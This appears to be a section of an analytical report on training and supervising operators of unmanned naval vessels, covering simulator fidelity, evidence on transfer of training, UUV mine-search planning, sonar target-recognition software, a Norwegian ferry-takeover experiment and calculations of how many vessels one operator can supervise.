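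Military simulators for other jobs already work this way. BAE Systems' *Mine Warfare Training* describes a minehunting simulator, based on a Royal Navy trainer, that lets instructors analyse each student's actions and replay the exercise. According to the U.S. Navy, instructors using submarine radio room trainers can degrade the equipment in stages by simulating cut wires, damaged parts or fires. Staged failures also suit training for unmanned vessels, because an operator who loses a camera or has a weak communications link often still has a partly working vessel and must decide whether to continue.

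### Physical and functional fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real thing. Physical fidelity concerns what the trainee sees, hears and touches, such as the layout of the controls. Functional fidelity concerns whether the simulated vessel responds to commands, weather and faults as the real one would.

A simulator for a crewed ship needs expensive equipment to achieve high physical fidelity. The Canadian Navy's bridge simulator, for example, had a view of nearly 360 degrees by 2003. The operator of an unmanned vessel works at a console, so a supplier can achieve almost perfect physical fidelity by using the same console in the simulator, as Greensea does. Such a simulator is easy to overrate, because the simulated vessel may still turn too quickly, stop too soon or ignore the current even when the console is accurate.

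Greensea calls its physics engine "accurate" but gives no measurements in its announcement. An earlier Greensea simulator, for bomb-disposal teams, used physics based on models of actual underwater vehicles, according to ROV Planet's *Greensea Launches EOD Workspace Simulator* (2021). That is a sensible starting point, but a buyer would still want to test the simulator, perhaps by driving a real Bayonet across a surveyed stretch of seabed, sending the same commands to the simulated robot and comparing the two tracks. For a USV operator, the "extreme visual realism" that ST Engineering claims matters less than an accurate turning circle, unless the simulated camera picture is so clear that trainees get used to spotting boats that spray would hide at sea.

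The fidelity a simulator needs depends on the task. USNI News' *Navy Expanding Use of Virtual Trainers for Surface Ship Crews* (2020) reports that the US Navy has used a microphone and a screen for practising spoken commands and the rules of the road, while its largest trainers reproduce much of a warship's combat centre. A USV operator could use a laptop to learn to classify crossing and overtaking vessels, but learning when to take control requires a simulated vessel that makes the same decisions as the real one.

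### Running the vessel's own software

Supervisors spend much of their training learning to predict what a program will do. When one of Singapore's patrol USVs meets an obstacle, its software works out a manoeuvre, avoids the obstacle and returns to the planned path without the operator, as Koh (2021) describes in the Singapore armed forces' magazine. If a supplier wrote a simplified copy of that software for the simulator, in which the vessel stopped after the manoeuvre and waited for instructions, trainees would learn to send it on its way by hand. If they did the same at sea, they would interrupt a vessel that was already turning back correctly, perhaps close to the ship it had just avoided.

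A simulated vessel that performs better than the real one is more dangerous than one that performs worse. If the simulated vessel always gives way a mile from other traffic and the real one sometimes fails to, the operator will wait for the real vessel to turn when it isn't going to.

The simplest remedy is to connect the real autonomy software to the simulated sea, as Greensea says it has done. The US Navy took a similar approach with a sonar trainer for its destroyers and cruisers, which it says replaces the shipboard equipment with a virtual version but runs "real tactical code". The Navy also hired SeeByte to upgrade Neptune, the autonomy software for its Mk 18 family of underwater vehicles, and to supply a training and simulation toolkit, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Upgrade for US Navy UUV Autonomy Capabilities* (2022). Using one supplier should make the software and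 toolkit easier to update together. Neptune matches search areas and objectives to the vehicles available and adapts its plans, so an imitation that followed fixed routes would leave out the behaviour operators most need to understand. ST Engineering's brochure does not specify whether its simulator runs a vessel's own autonomy software or an imitation.

Real software can still mislead trainees if the simulated sensors give it perfect information. If a simulator gave the Charles River research boat's software the exact position of every vessel, trainees would never see it lose track of other boats near the bank and would conclude that it misses nothing. Target recognition software may also find objects on a simulated seabed far more easily than real ones half-buried in mud, or less easily if its makers trained it only on real sonar. Operators would then learn to trust it too much or too little.

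Staging a takeover is also harder when the software is real. An instructor can order an imitation to turn the wrong way, but the real program will usually do the right thing. ST Engineering's brochure mentions faults that affect the console equipment, but not bad decisions by the vessel. It is probably best to corrupt the data the software receives, for instance by hiding a boat from the radar or giving a ship's AIS signal a false course. The program then makes a mistake it could make at sea, and the trainee sees how that mistake looks on the screen.

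### Counting the sea hours that practice saves

Transfer of training can be negative as well as positive, if the simulator teaches habits that trainees then have to unlearn on the real vessel. One way to put a number on it is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (sea hours needed without the simulator − sea hours needed after using it) / simulator hours

In an invented example, new operators need 10 hours at sea to reach the required standard. A similar group that first spends 5 hours in the simulator needs only 7. The ratio is (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 0.6 hours at sea. If the second group needed 11 hours at sea, the ratio would be −0.2, because the simulator training would have added an hour at sea instead of saving any.

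A ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile because simulator hours are usually cheaper. If an hour at sea costs $1,000 and an hour in the simulator costs $200, the 5 simulator hours cost $1,000 and save $3,000. If another 5 simulator hours reduce the sea time only from 7 hours to 6, the average ratio for all ten is 0.4, but that average hides the fact that each of the last five saves only 0.2 hours at sea. That saving is worth $200, the same as the cost of a simulator hour, so there is no financial reason to add more.

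The ratio is meaningful only if both groups have similar experience and meet the same standard at sea. The assessors should not know who has used the simulator. Above all, someone has to measure performance on the real vessel, a step that accounts of simulator training often leave out.

### The evidence from crewed ships

Yardley, Thie and colleagues (2003), in *Use of Simulation for Training in the U.S. Navy Surface Force*, examined the training of destroyer crews for RAND, a research organisation, at the Navy's request. The Navy had approved 58 of the 271 required exercises for completion in port, but ships that were not deployed still completed them at sea 80% of the time. Crews could not earn credit in simulators ashore because the rules required them to use the ship's own equipment. Some training officials feared that more simulation would weaken professional competence, but they did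 not say how they would measure it.

RAND's researchers could not measure whether the practice carries over to sea either. They counted where crews did their exercises and did not compare how well differently trained crews performed. They thought simulation would probably be at least as effective as sea training for many skills, but inferred this from the practice of other organisations, such as airlines, merchant shipping and the Canadian Navy. Their main recommendations included setting clear measures of effectiveness.

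Their most useful comparison comes from aviation. The French maritime patrol force had required 15 flights to qualify an aircrew, but replaced them with 10 to 12 simulator sessions and two flights, the second of which was the examination. The formula should not be used here to divide the 13 flights saved by the number of sessions, which would give a ratio of between 1.1 and 1.3, because the force chose those numbers for its syllabus and they do not show whether the new crews flew as well as the old ones. The final examination in a real aircraft is the part worth copying, since it at least catches crews who can perform only in the simulator.

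Aviation trainers also told RAND that simulators worked well for learning to set up equipment and use switches, while live training was better for skills that combine perception and movement. This is mildly encouraging for unmanned vessels, whose operators do much of their work through menus and displays. They also warned that simulators can become predictable, teach inappropriate skills and give trainees a false sense of accomplishment. For example, an operator who has memorised when the cargo vessel appears will score well on that exercise but may be no better at keeping a lookout.

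The US Navy has expanded its simulator training since the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* were involved in fatal collisions in 2017, and has set up two Mariner Skills Training Centers, in San Diego and Norfolk. Surface warfare officers used to spend about 300 hours in bridge simulators and can now expect more than 800, according to *A new era of maritime excellence* (Goulette, 2026). They must also pass ship-handling assessments at important points in their careers, and instructors can recreate past accidents. Goulette, writing for the Navy's surface warfare school, calls the effect on the fleet "transformative", but his evidence is training hours, equipment and spending. He does not compare the later ship-handling of officers trained before and after the change, or give collision rates for the two periods.

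Even collision rates would be hard to interpret, because serious collisions are rare and the Navy added new courses and assessments along with the simulator hours. Assessors on the bridge could instead score routine manoeuvres, such as approaching a pier or giving way to a crossing ship, and compare officers with different amounts of simulator time.

Surface Warfare Officers School Command's *Maritime Modernized Training* (2019) comes closer to measuring transfer. It reports that graduates of a virtual Navy course for engineering plant technicians qualified aboard ship nearly twice as fast as sailors who had not taken it. The course covered 67% of the qualification standards, leaving about a third to learn aboard. If virtual practice had fully replaced practice aboard, and every item took equally long, graduates should have qualified about three times as fast. The smaller gain suggests that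 they had to repeat some of the work on the real plant, though the items may simply differ in length. The school does not give the length of the course, so the ratio cannot be calculated, and qualifying sooner does not prove that a sailor does the job better.

Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF, makes a similar claim for a simulation centre that trains crews of its littoral mission vessels, which are crewed patrol ships. Its *RSS Daring* says the centre cuts total training time for each ship by up to 60%. But the older training it uses for comparison already included several simulators in separate places, as well as time at sea. Bringing the training together may account for much of the saving, whatever the quality of the simulation.

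Trainees' opinions are easier to collect than evidence that practice carries over to sea. In March 2026 sailors in Norfolk and San Diego wore virtual-reality headsets and steered the same simulated destroyer into port, using a portable system called VIBRaNT. They set the weather and added hazards such as shoals and oil rigs. One sailor said the system "exceeded my expectations" (Duffie, 2026, *‘VIBRaNT’ Display*). Sailors who enjoy a simulator will probably use it more, which is useful in a system meant for practice aboard ship. But their enjoyment does not show that they will steer the real destroyer any better, and the Navy was still testing the system.

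### What navies report about unmanned operators

Singapore has both a supplier of USV simulators and USVs on patrol, but Tham's article on the navy's USV crews mentions simulation only as a way of testing the vessel's software, and gives no navy verdict on a simulator for training. The navy began unmanned patrols of the busy Singapore Strait in January 2025. A crew of two controls each vessel from ashore. The operator sets the mission and plots the course, and the team leader controls the weapons, loudspeaker and other equipment. Tham reports that both crew members in his article trained for about three months, and that the team leader's training included driving a small craft and learning the rules of the road at sea.

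Koh reported in 2021 that conscripts would need 20% less training to operate a USV than to serve on a crewed ship. The squadron's commander attributed this to an intuitive console and to operators skipping subjects such as firefighting, towing and replenishment at sea. The reduction is therefore not evidence about simulators. Singapore may have more to report later, because ST Engineering announced in 2025 that it would supply the navy with a "high-fidelity simulation system" for operators of unmanned minehunting craft (Janes, 2025).

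The Royal Navy's *Minehunting course gives sailors the edge in using uncrewed equipment* (2026) describes training for SeaCat, a set of underwater vehicles for minehunting, and does not mention a simulator. The manufacturers taught a small group of sailors, who then wrote a course for their colleagues. It covers mission planning, launch and recovery, data analysis and routine maintenance. The commander of the squadron involved called his team "confident in operation of the system", and a trainee praised the instructors. Confidence is an ambiguous result, because operators who are too sure of autonomous vehicles may check them less. The course is temporary and a new training system begins in 2028, so the Royal Navy has time to record how well its present operators perform and then compare them with those who follow.

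A British course is closer to the job of supervising autonomous vessels in traffic. SeaBot Maritime, a training company, teaches supervisors of remote operations centres to manage several vessels at once. Students use GuardianAI, a working command-and-control system, connected to a ship simulator made by BMT, an engineering consultancy. The first group included people from a survey company and the Nigerian Navy, according to BMT's *Advancing autonomous mission supervision through realistic simulation*. BMT claims they gained "confidence and competence" but gives no scores, and as the supplier it has an interest in a good result.

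None of these companies or navies reports a comparison at sea between operators who practised in a simulator and those who did not. The Indian Navy's diving support ships *Nistar* and *Nipun* may be among the easiest places to make one. Halldale's *Indian Navy Brings ROV Simulator On Board* reports that they carry both remotely operated underwater vehicles and a simulator for them. A crew could practise a search in the simulator, repeat it with the real vehicle on the same voyage, and compare its time and errors with those of a crew that had not practised. So far, the published praise concerns the trainees' confidence and comes from a manager at the company that helped deliver the system.

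For operators of surface vessels, counting the sea hours a simulator saves would miss much of its benefit. A trainee could supervise a USV at sea for ten hours without meeting a dangerous crossing, while an instructor can create ten in the simulator in an afternoon. A fairer test would put both groups through the same planned encounters at sea. Each operator would supervise a USV from ashore while a safety crew aboard stood ready to take over, as safety crews did when Singapore tested its vessels. A second boat would cross ahead at a generous distance. Because the console is the same in the simulator and at sea, the same kinds of recordings could show when each operator noticed the boat and whether any intervention was correct. The closest encounters are too dangerous to stage with real vessels, so a navy may have to rely on simulator scores alone for those.

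## Supervising underwater vehicles that are mostly out of contact

Operators of a surface vessel can take control when they see a dangerous crossing on the console, but operators of an underwater vehicle usually have no live picture and no quick way to intervene once it dives. They therefore do most of their supervising before it leaves and after it returns, as with the US Navy's minehunting vehicles. Most of the evidence here is military, though one of the experiments on reading sonar images used university students.

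The U.S. Navy's Mk 18 family has two models. Swordfish, the Mod 1, is small enough to carry by hand. Kingfish, the Mod 2, belongs to a class of vehicles that displace about 500 pounds (230 kilograms) and can run for 20 to 40 hours, according to *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Independent Test and Evaluation* (2014), by Ervin, Madden and Pollitt of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which tests the family independently for the Navy. The Navy says more than 90 Kingfish have been delivered since production began in 2012. The vehicles are useful mainly because they keep people out of minefields, but they also save time. After the clearance of the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003, a Navy commander estimated that the work would have taken 20 days longer without the Mk 18's predecessors.

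### What sound can carry

Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle has neither satellite positioning nor an ordinary data link. Sound travels much further, but slowly, at about 1,500 metres per second. A message from a vehicle 10 kilometres away takes 6.7 seconds to reach the operator, and the reply takes just as long. At 3 knots, or about 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle moves about 20 metres before even an instant reply can arrive, so it must avoid a wreck 15 metres ahead without the operator's help.

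Acoustic links also have low data rates. Over distances of kilometres, modems for small vehicles typically carry from about a hundred to a few thousand bits per second. A sonar image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, contains 8 million bits. Sending it at 5,000 bits per second would take almost 27 minutes, during which the vehicle would travel about 2.5 kilometres. The link can carry a position, a battery level or an order to abandon the mission, but an operator cannot use it to watch the survey as it happens.

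### Planning a search

Kingfish therefore follows a programmed mission, according to Marine Technology News' *Navy UUV Tests Completed, Deployed to Fifth Fleet*. Operators use software called COIN to plan the mission and analyse the results. Ervin and his colleagues report that the Navy required any manufacturer competing for later orders to make its vehicles work with COIN, so operators should not have to learn a new planning system for every vehicle.

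Much of the plan is geometry. Suppose a vehicle must search one square kilometre with a side-scan sonar, which sends pulses out to both sides and forms one line of an image from each pulse's echoes. If the sonar reaches 75 metres on each side, a pulse takes 0.1 seconds to travel out and back. At 3 knots the vehicle moves 15 centimetres in that time, so a mine half a metre long appears in about three lines of the image. Side-scan sonar produces a poor image of the seabed directly below it. The planner therefore sets the lanes 70 metres apart, and each lane covers the strip beneath its neighbours. The search needs about 15 lanes and takes 2.7 hours, plus time for turns.

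Doubling the sonar's range would halve the number of lanes, but the vehicle would move 31 centimetres between pulses, so the same mine would appear in only one or two lines. A planner in a hurry can therefore produce a complete map in which mines are very hard to recognise.

The plan also has to cover the decisions that an operator would otherwise make during the mission. It sets a maximum depth, a minimum height above the seabed and areas the vehicle must not enter. It lists the conditions for aborting, such as a leak, a low battery or a current too strong to make progress against, and what to do in each case. Surfacing immediately after a fault could bring the vehicle up under a ferry or in view of an enemy, so the planner may prefer to send it to a recovery point first. If the vehicle may leave its lane for a second look at a suspicious object, the plan should limit these detours, because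 each one uses energy needed for the rest of the search.

Navigation requires a similar compromise. Without satellite positioning, the vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows. If it drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it could be 75 metres off after 15 kilometres, more than the distance between two lanes. Surfacing for a satellite fix would correct this but might reveal the vehicle. MarineLink's *AUV Deployment by the U.S. Navy 5th Fleet* presents Kingfish's ability to stay submerged for a whole mission as protection against an enemy. Under an older Navy requirement for a submarine-launched vehicle, reproduced in FAS's *Long Term Mine Reconnaissance System*, the vehicle would come up to shallow depths periodically for navigation updates and radio contact, but these ascents were to be few and short.

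### From launch to the second check

The crew usually launches Kingfish from an 11-metre inflatable boat, which a larger ship carries to the area. According to MarineLink, the small boat makes the launch harder to detect and the search area harder to work out. Feedback from sailors who tried the vehicles led to better launch and recovery gear, lights for working in poor visibility, and more rugged computers with larger screens.

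When the vehicle is back aboard, operators check two things. The first is whether it carried out the plan. Its logs show where it went, how high above the seabed it travelled and whether the sonar worked throughout. Three minutes without sonar leave almost 280 metres of a lane unsearched. If operators overlook this gap, the record will show the strip as searched and free of mines.

In the second check, operators go through the images of the seabed, mark objects that could be mines and pass the results to MEDAL, the Navy's planning software for mine warfare. Divers or other vehicles can then investigate the objects, which wastes time if they turn out not to be mines. If operators miss a mine, a ship may be lost.

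Ervin and colleagues describe blind trials in which the Navy tested the whole sequence. Fleet operators received a mission with little or no notice, planned the search, ran it and reported what they had found, without knowing where the testers had put the exercise mines. They worked by day and night, over different types of seabed and in seas up to state 3 (waves of roughly a metre).

One measure was the probability of calling a harmless object a mine. If testers place 20 harmless objects and operators call three of them mines, the figure is 15%. But the early sonars made some ordinary objects look like mines, so the testers placed objects that did not produce mine-like echoes. This made the result easier to interpret, but probably also made performance look better than it would be on real seabeds, which have plenty of rocks and rubbish that resemble mines. The testers partly made up for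 this by reporting how many false contacts operators found in each area.

### Learning to read the seabed

In a side-scan image, an object on the seabed usually appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. The shadow shows the object's height. On a flat seabed,

height of object = height of sonar × length of shadow / distance to the end of the shadow

If the sonar is 5 metres above the seabed and an object's 5-metre shadow ends 50 metres away, the object is half a metre high. At 20 metres, the same object casts a shadow of only 2.2 metres. A trainee who has learned to look for one typical mine shape will miss mines that the vehicle passes at another distance or height. Interpreting these images is part of a Mk 18 operator's job, according to the description of the operators' classification code that Halldale obtained.

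People differ greatly in how well they detect changes in sonar images. Barrett (2008), in *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested change detection, in which an operator compares a new survey with an old one and looks only for objects that have appeared since. After a mine threat, this could save a port from investigating old debris, such as refrigerators, on the seabed. Barrett showed members of the general public ten pairs of images and asked them to find two added objects in each pair. He varied the size of the objects, the clutter on the seabed, and the height and direction of the sonar. A statistical model based on these conditions predicted the results only roughly, and adding the identity of each participant improved it greatly. A navy that plans a search using the average operator's detection rate may therefore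 badly misjudge how well a particular operator will perform.

Practice can quickly improve how well people detect mines in sonar images, at least at first. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) gave 70 people from a Canadian university a training round with feedback, then tested them on sonar images, half of which contained a mine. Participants judged 70% of the images correctly in their first unaided round and 84% in their second.

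The mines in that experiment were synthetic. The researchers measured the noise in a real image of the seabed, applied it to an ideal picture of a mine and inserted the result with a plausible shadow. With synthetic mines, an instructor can control how many there are and how hard they are to see, and always knows the correct answer. But the images may be too clean. If the program never produces a mine half-buried in sand or covered in weed, trainees will not learn to look for one. Real images contain these complications, but they are expensive because someone has to place objects on the seabed and survey them. Kessel compared a recognition program with the average of ten people, using a library with 234 man-made, mine-like objects placed for the purpose and 105 examples of natural clutter. It might be sensible to train operators mostly on synthetic mines and test them on real images.

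### Software that marks possible mines

In minehunting, automatic target recognition draws a box or circle around anything in sonar images that looks like a mine. Early programs relied on features that engineers chose by hand, such as the geometry of echo and shadow, as *Mine-JEPA* (2026) recounts. Newer ones use neural networks, which learn the features from labelled examples. Few labelled sonar images are available, and a network can easily learn accidental features of one stretch of seabed.

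Testing a target-recognition network on sonar images from a place left out of its training helps show whether it works in new locations. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) compared 14 networks of different sizes and types using images from three places. They trained the networks on images from two places and tested them on the third, repeating this for each place. The larger versions were often substantially better and never worse, although engineers have often preferred small networks for sonar because large ones can memorise a small set of examples. Performance also depended on the training methods, which included first training networks on other kinds of picture, such as photographs and medical ultrasound, and altering the sonar images to create more variety.

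Some of these alterations break the physics of sonar, for example by putting a shadow on the side facing the vehicle. Moore and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such unphysical changes helped networks more than realistic ones did. Human trainees would probably learn the wrong lesson from the same images, so a navy should not assume that one set can train both.

One of their two measures of accuracy also uses whichever alarm threshold gives the best score. At sea, somebody has to choose the threshold before knowing where the mines are, and that choice largely determines the operator's workload. Knocton and colleagues simulated software at two settings. The cautious setting marked 90% of the mines but raised a false alarm on 24% of the images without mines. The other marked 78% of the mines and raised a false alarm on 12% of the images without them.

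Half the images in the experiment contained a mine, so most alarms were correct at either setting. Mines are far rarer at sea. If 10 images out of 1,000 contain a mine, the cautious setting finds nine of them and raises about 238 false alarms, so only one alarm in 27 is real. The other setting finds about eight and raises 119 false alarms, so one alarm in 16 is real. An operator who has dismissed 20 rocks in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is a mine.

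The software did not make the students more accurate. They judged 81% and 82% of the images correctly with it, compared with 84% in their second round without it. But telling participants the false-alarm rate in advance, which would be easy to do in a training course, helped them keep a steadier standard for reporting mines. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more alarms. Informed participants also trusted the software more.

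### Thirty-six trained operators

Students may be poor judges of when to rely on the software. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested active-duty personnel who had formal training in the task, and analysed results from 36 of them. Each searched long strips of real seabed images with ten synthetic targets inserted, five of them of the type relevant to the mission. They did this four times in about 24 hours without sleep, once without the software and three times with it. The unaided session was always in the morning or early evening of the first day.

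When rested, operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. Their false-alarm rates were 82.1% with the software and 80.2% without it, but these high rates depend on an unusual definition. The researchers divided false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections. Without the software, a correct rejection meant correctly labelling one of the five targets of another type, so rocks that the operator rightly ignored didn't count. An operator who labelled four of these targets correctly and wrongly marked 16 other objects would score 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 12% and 24% in the Canadian experiment.

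How the operators used the software helps explain why it made so little difference. In the rested session, they accepted about 27% of its false alarms and rejected about 22% of its correct detections. The researchers kept the software's own detection rate secret, so readers cannot tell whether the operators did better than it would have alone.

Detection changed little through the night, from 80.5% to 78.3%. Smith and colleagues had expected the software to protect tired operators, but no operator was tested tired without it, so the experiment cannot show that it did. Operators also had more practice by the last search, which they finished in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 minutes for the search they did rested with the software.

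Fatigue had a clearer effect on the operators' judgement of their own work. They rated their confidence about each object from 1 to 5. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one mistaken report, the correct one had the higher rating about 75% of the time when operators were rested and 70% at the end of the night, counting ties as half. The drop is small, but commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object, so a tired operator can misdirect the next mission even without missing more mines.

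A second analyst could reduce the number of missed mines. If two people each miss 21% of the mines independently, together they will miss only about 4%. In practice they will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the gain will be smaller. Another approach is to divide the seabed between experts and algorithms. *Human in the Loop for Autonomous Underwater Threat Recognition* (2019) did this with real images from minehunting exercises off Belgium, using a map of how difficult each part of the seabed was. This could let experts concentrate on the areas where they are most useful.

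### Vehicles that stay away for weeks

A Kingfish crew can correct a bad plan the next day. Orca, the US Navy's extra-large vehicle, and Ghost Shark, which Anduril developed with the Australian navy, are meant for much longer voyages. A vehicle that travels at 3 knots for 30 days covers 2,160 nautical miles, and its operators may not discover a mistake from the second day until the fifth week.

On such a voyage the vehicle has to decide for itself whether a fault is serious enough to turn back, whether it knows its position well enough to continue and whether it can safely surface among ships to get a position fix. Checking afterwards also works less well when the vehicle does something irreversible. If a Kingfish misses part of its area, it can search again, but if Orca lays a mine in the wrong place, the mine is already a danger to other ships. The plan could forbid Orca to release a mine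 when its estimated position error exceeds a set limit, though this depends on the vehicle estimating that error accurately.

Operators can help discover which behaviours such vehicles need. In 2020 the US Navy's UUV squadron had an extra-large prototype, two Razorbacks, LTV-38 and a second test vehicle like it. USNI News reported that Patchin, the squadron's commander, was pushing his test vehicles to their limits to send the programme office a list of behaviours that his operators needed and the prototypes lacked. The tests revealed the navigation errors of the anchored LTV-38. Because these errors were found on a prototype, the Navy could still change the design of the production vehicles.

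Patchin also expected submariners to find the change harder than surface sailors would. Submariners train on nuclear submarines, where they expect almost perfect reliability, and an affordable UUV cannot offer that. Their caution may help when they write abort conditions, but if they make every small fault a reason to turn back, the vehicle will seldom finish a mission.

Long voyages are also hard to test in quantity. Before the Navy sent Kingfish to the Middle East, it ran more than 30 sorties in 15 days of mock deployment in the Gulf of Mexico, Marine Technology News reported. Thirty month-long voyages with one large vehicle would take two and a half years. Testers will have to simulate many voyages and learn more from each real one, for example by introducing faults on purpose. A long voyage without trouble is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of how the vehicle would respond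 to a fault.

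## An experiment on taking control of an autonomous vessel from shore

An operator ashore can usually take control of a surface vessel within seconds if the data link works, but may not understand the situation soon enough to use that control. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 people at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, using simulated ferries. Almost all the evidence in this section is civilian.

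### Two interventions and five factors

The participants worked in NTNU's Shore Control Lab, which Alsos, Veitch and colleagues describe as a flexible research facility for a time when ships' operators move ashore (*NTNU Shore Control Lab*, 2022). The participants supervised the ferries in the Gemini simulator and had to step in if something was about to go wrong. Veitch's published dataset (2023) contains measures of their performance and reaction time.

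Each participant intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover without warning from the software. The two are hard to compare because the handover always came first. By the time of the takeover, participants had practised once and knew that the ferries could get into trouble. An operator who has gone months without an emergency would probably be slower.

The researchers varied five things:

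| Factor | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Video-game players or expert navigators | Neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive watching before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but performance only slightly |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

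Five factors with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. This kind of design needs relatively few participants because each one counts towards all five comparisons. The 16 people with one ferry, for example, include equal numbers of gamers and navigators, so a difference in skill between those two groups cannot be mistaken for an effect of the number of ferries.

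But 16 people is still a small group. When two groups of 16 differ in their average score, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the standard deviation of reaction times were 8 seconds, the margin would be nearly 6 seconds either way, which is a lot when only 20 are available. Allowing for the other four factors in the analysis can reduce the margin somewhat, but an experiment of this size can still easily miss a moderate effect. The results for skill and watching time therefore do not show that either is unimportant.

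In an earlier version under the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported different results for skill and watching time. Skill influenced performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, to the gamers' advantage, and watching time had an effect in combination with time pressure. Tests of such combinations involve even fewer people. Comparing gamers and navigators who each had three ferries would leave eight people in each group and a margin of error of about one standard deviation. The effects of three vessels, short time and missing decision support deserve more confidence because they appear in both versions.

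### Gamers and navigators

The result for skill gives navies only weak support for recruiting gamers who haven't spent years at sea. The critical events lasted a minute at most, which favours people who work quickly at a screen. A navigator's experience may matter more 15 minutes earlier, when two distant vessels are on courses that will become dangerous and a small change of plan would keep them apart.

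The simulator may also have suited the gamers. *Developing a video game for research and prototyping of unmanned maritime vessels* (2022) describes a simulator that Hanssen built at the same university to test how people monitor autonomous ferries. He found that game features helped participants feel like remote operators, but warned that too much attention to the game could make the simulator less accurate. Gamers will get used to such a simulator sooner than navigators, and may lose some of that advantage on a real console.

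*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports on two other Norwegian simulator exercises, in which the novices were gamers and the experts were navigators. Some of the display designs were particularly challenging for the gamers. A navy deciding whom to recruit would therefore have to test candidates on the console it intends to use.

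### What fits into 20 seconds

In 20 seconds, a ferry moving at 5 knots covers about 50 metres, while a vessel at 18 knots covers 185 metres, more than four times the length of Seahawk. The faster vessel needs some of that distance to turn. Before it begins to respond, the operator has to notice the alarm, find the right vessel, understand the danger, choose an action and give the command.

In 2024 experiments on highly automated inland vessels, summarised in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), Shyshova and colleagues found that takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. That would help explain why Veitch's participants did worse with 20 seconds than with 60. An alarm set to sound 20 seconds before a collision would therefore probably come too late.

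### Thirty minutes and a four-hour watch

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare events over time, gives reasons to doubt that long watches are safe, despite the small effect of watching time.

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators in aircraft were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported each double step. They missed roughly one double step in six during the first half-hour and one in four during the second, and their performance declined only slowly after that. A 30-minute session would end just as the worse period began.

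Supervisors may do better than Mackworth's volunteers, because his signals were faint and brief, whereas a ferry on a collision course stays on the screen until someone acts. But they may also do worse, because the volunteers had about two dozen signals an hour to keep them interested, while the operator of a reliable vessel may wait weeks for one. Unlike operators at work, Veitch's participants also knew they were in an experiment and presumably expected something to happen during the session.

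Fatigue and boredom are separate problems. Smith and colleagues kept sonar analysts awake for a night, and the analysts still found mines about as well as before, but they were actively searching images. A supervisor whose vessel requires no intervention has no such task to help them stay awake, and may start looking at a phone.

Experiments on realistic watches take many hours. Thirty-two people watching for half an hour each add up to 16 hours, but with four-hour watches the total would be 128. If only one watch in five contained an emergency, so that participants would not expect one, observing 32 emergencies would take 640 hours. Navies could gather these hours during training by adding unannounced rare events to simulator watches that trainees have to stand anyway.

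Over months, operators may also lose the skills they need in an emergency. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe applies the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument to shore centres. Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the hard cases, which they become less able to handle through lack of practice. His example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation suddenly handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The expert navigators in Trondheim had learned their skills at sea, and might have done worse after two years of watching screens.

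### How many vessels one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots often estimate how many vehicles one person can manage with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends helping it. Dividing the first by the second and adding one, for the vehicle being helped, gives the fan-out, which is the number of vehicles one operator could in theory run. If a vessel works alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, its fan-out is 55 / 5 + 1 = 12.

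That operator would be busy for every minute of the watch, and the vessels would have to ask for help one after another. Real calls overlap. Take just three vessels, each of which needs help at random, on average once an hour, for five minutes. While the operator helps one, the other two make an average of 2 × 5 / 60 = 1/6 of a call between them. For random calls,

chance of at least one other call = 1 − e^(−1/6) ≈ 15%

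With 12 vessels, the average is 11 × 5 / 60, or 0.92 of a call, and the chance of an overlap rises to 60%. Even with three vessels, the operator makes about three interventions an hour and can expect an overlap roughly every two hours. If the operator finishes the first job before starting the second, the second vessel waits about two and a half minutes on average, which is far too long if its critical window is 20 or 60 seconds.

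Fan-out also leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what a neglected vessel was doing. If this adds one minute to each five-minute intervention, and each vessel still needs help once an hour, the estimate falls from 12 to 54 / 6 + 1 = 10. The calculation of overlaps is also optimistic because it treats the calls as independent. Fog or a failed satellite link may affect all the vessels at once, so that three calls arrive within a minute.

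Takeovers create a different difficulty, because a vessel that has not detected its own problem does not alert the operator, who has to keep checking all the vessels. If an operator checks three vessels in turn for 20 seconds each, and the first develops a problem just after the operator looks away, 40 seconds pass before the next check. That leaves 20 seconds of a 60-second window. An operator who supervises three vessels therefore faces two of the experiment's harder conditions at once.

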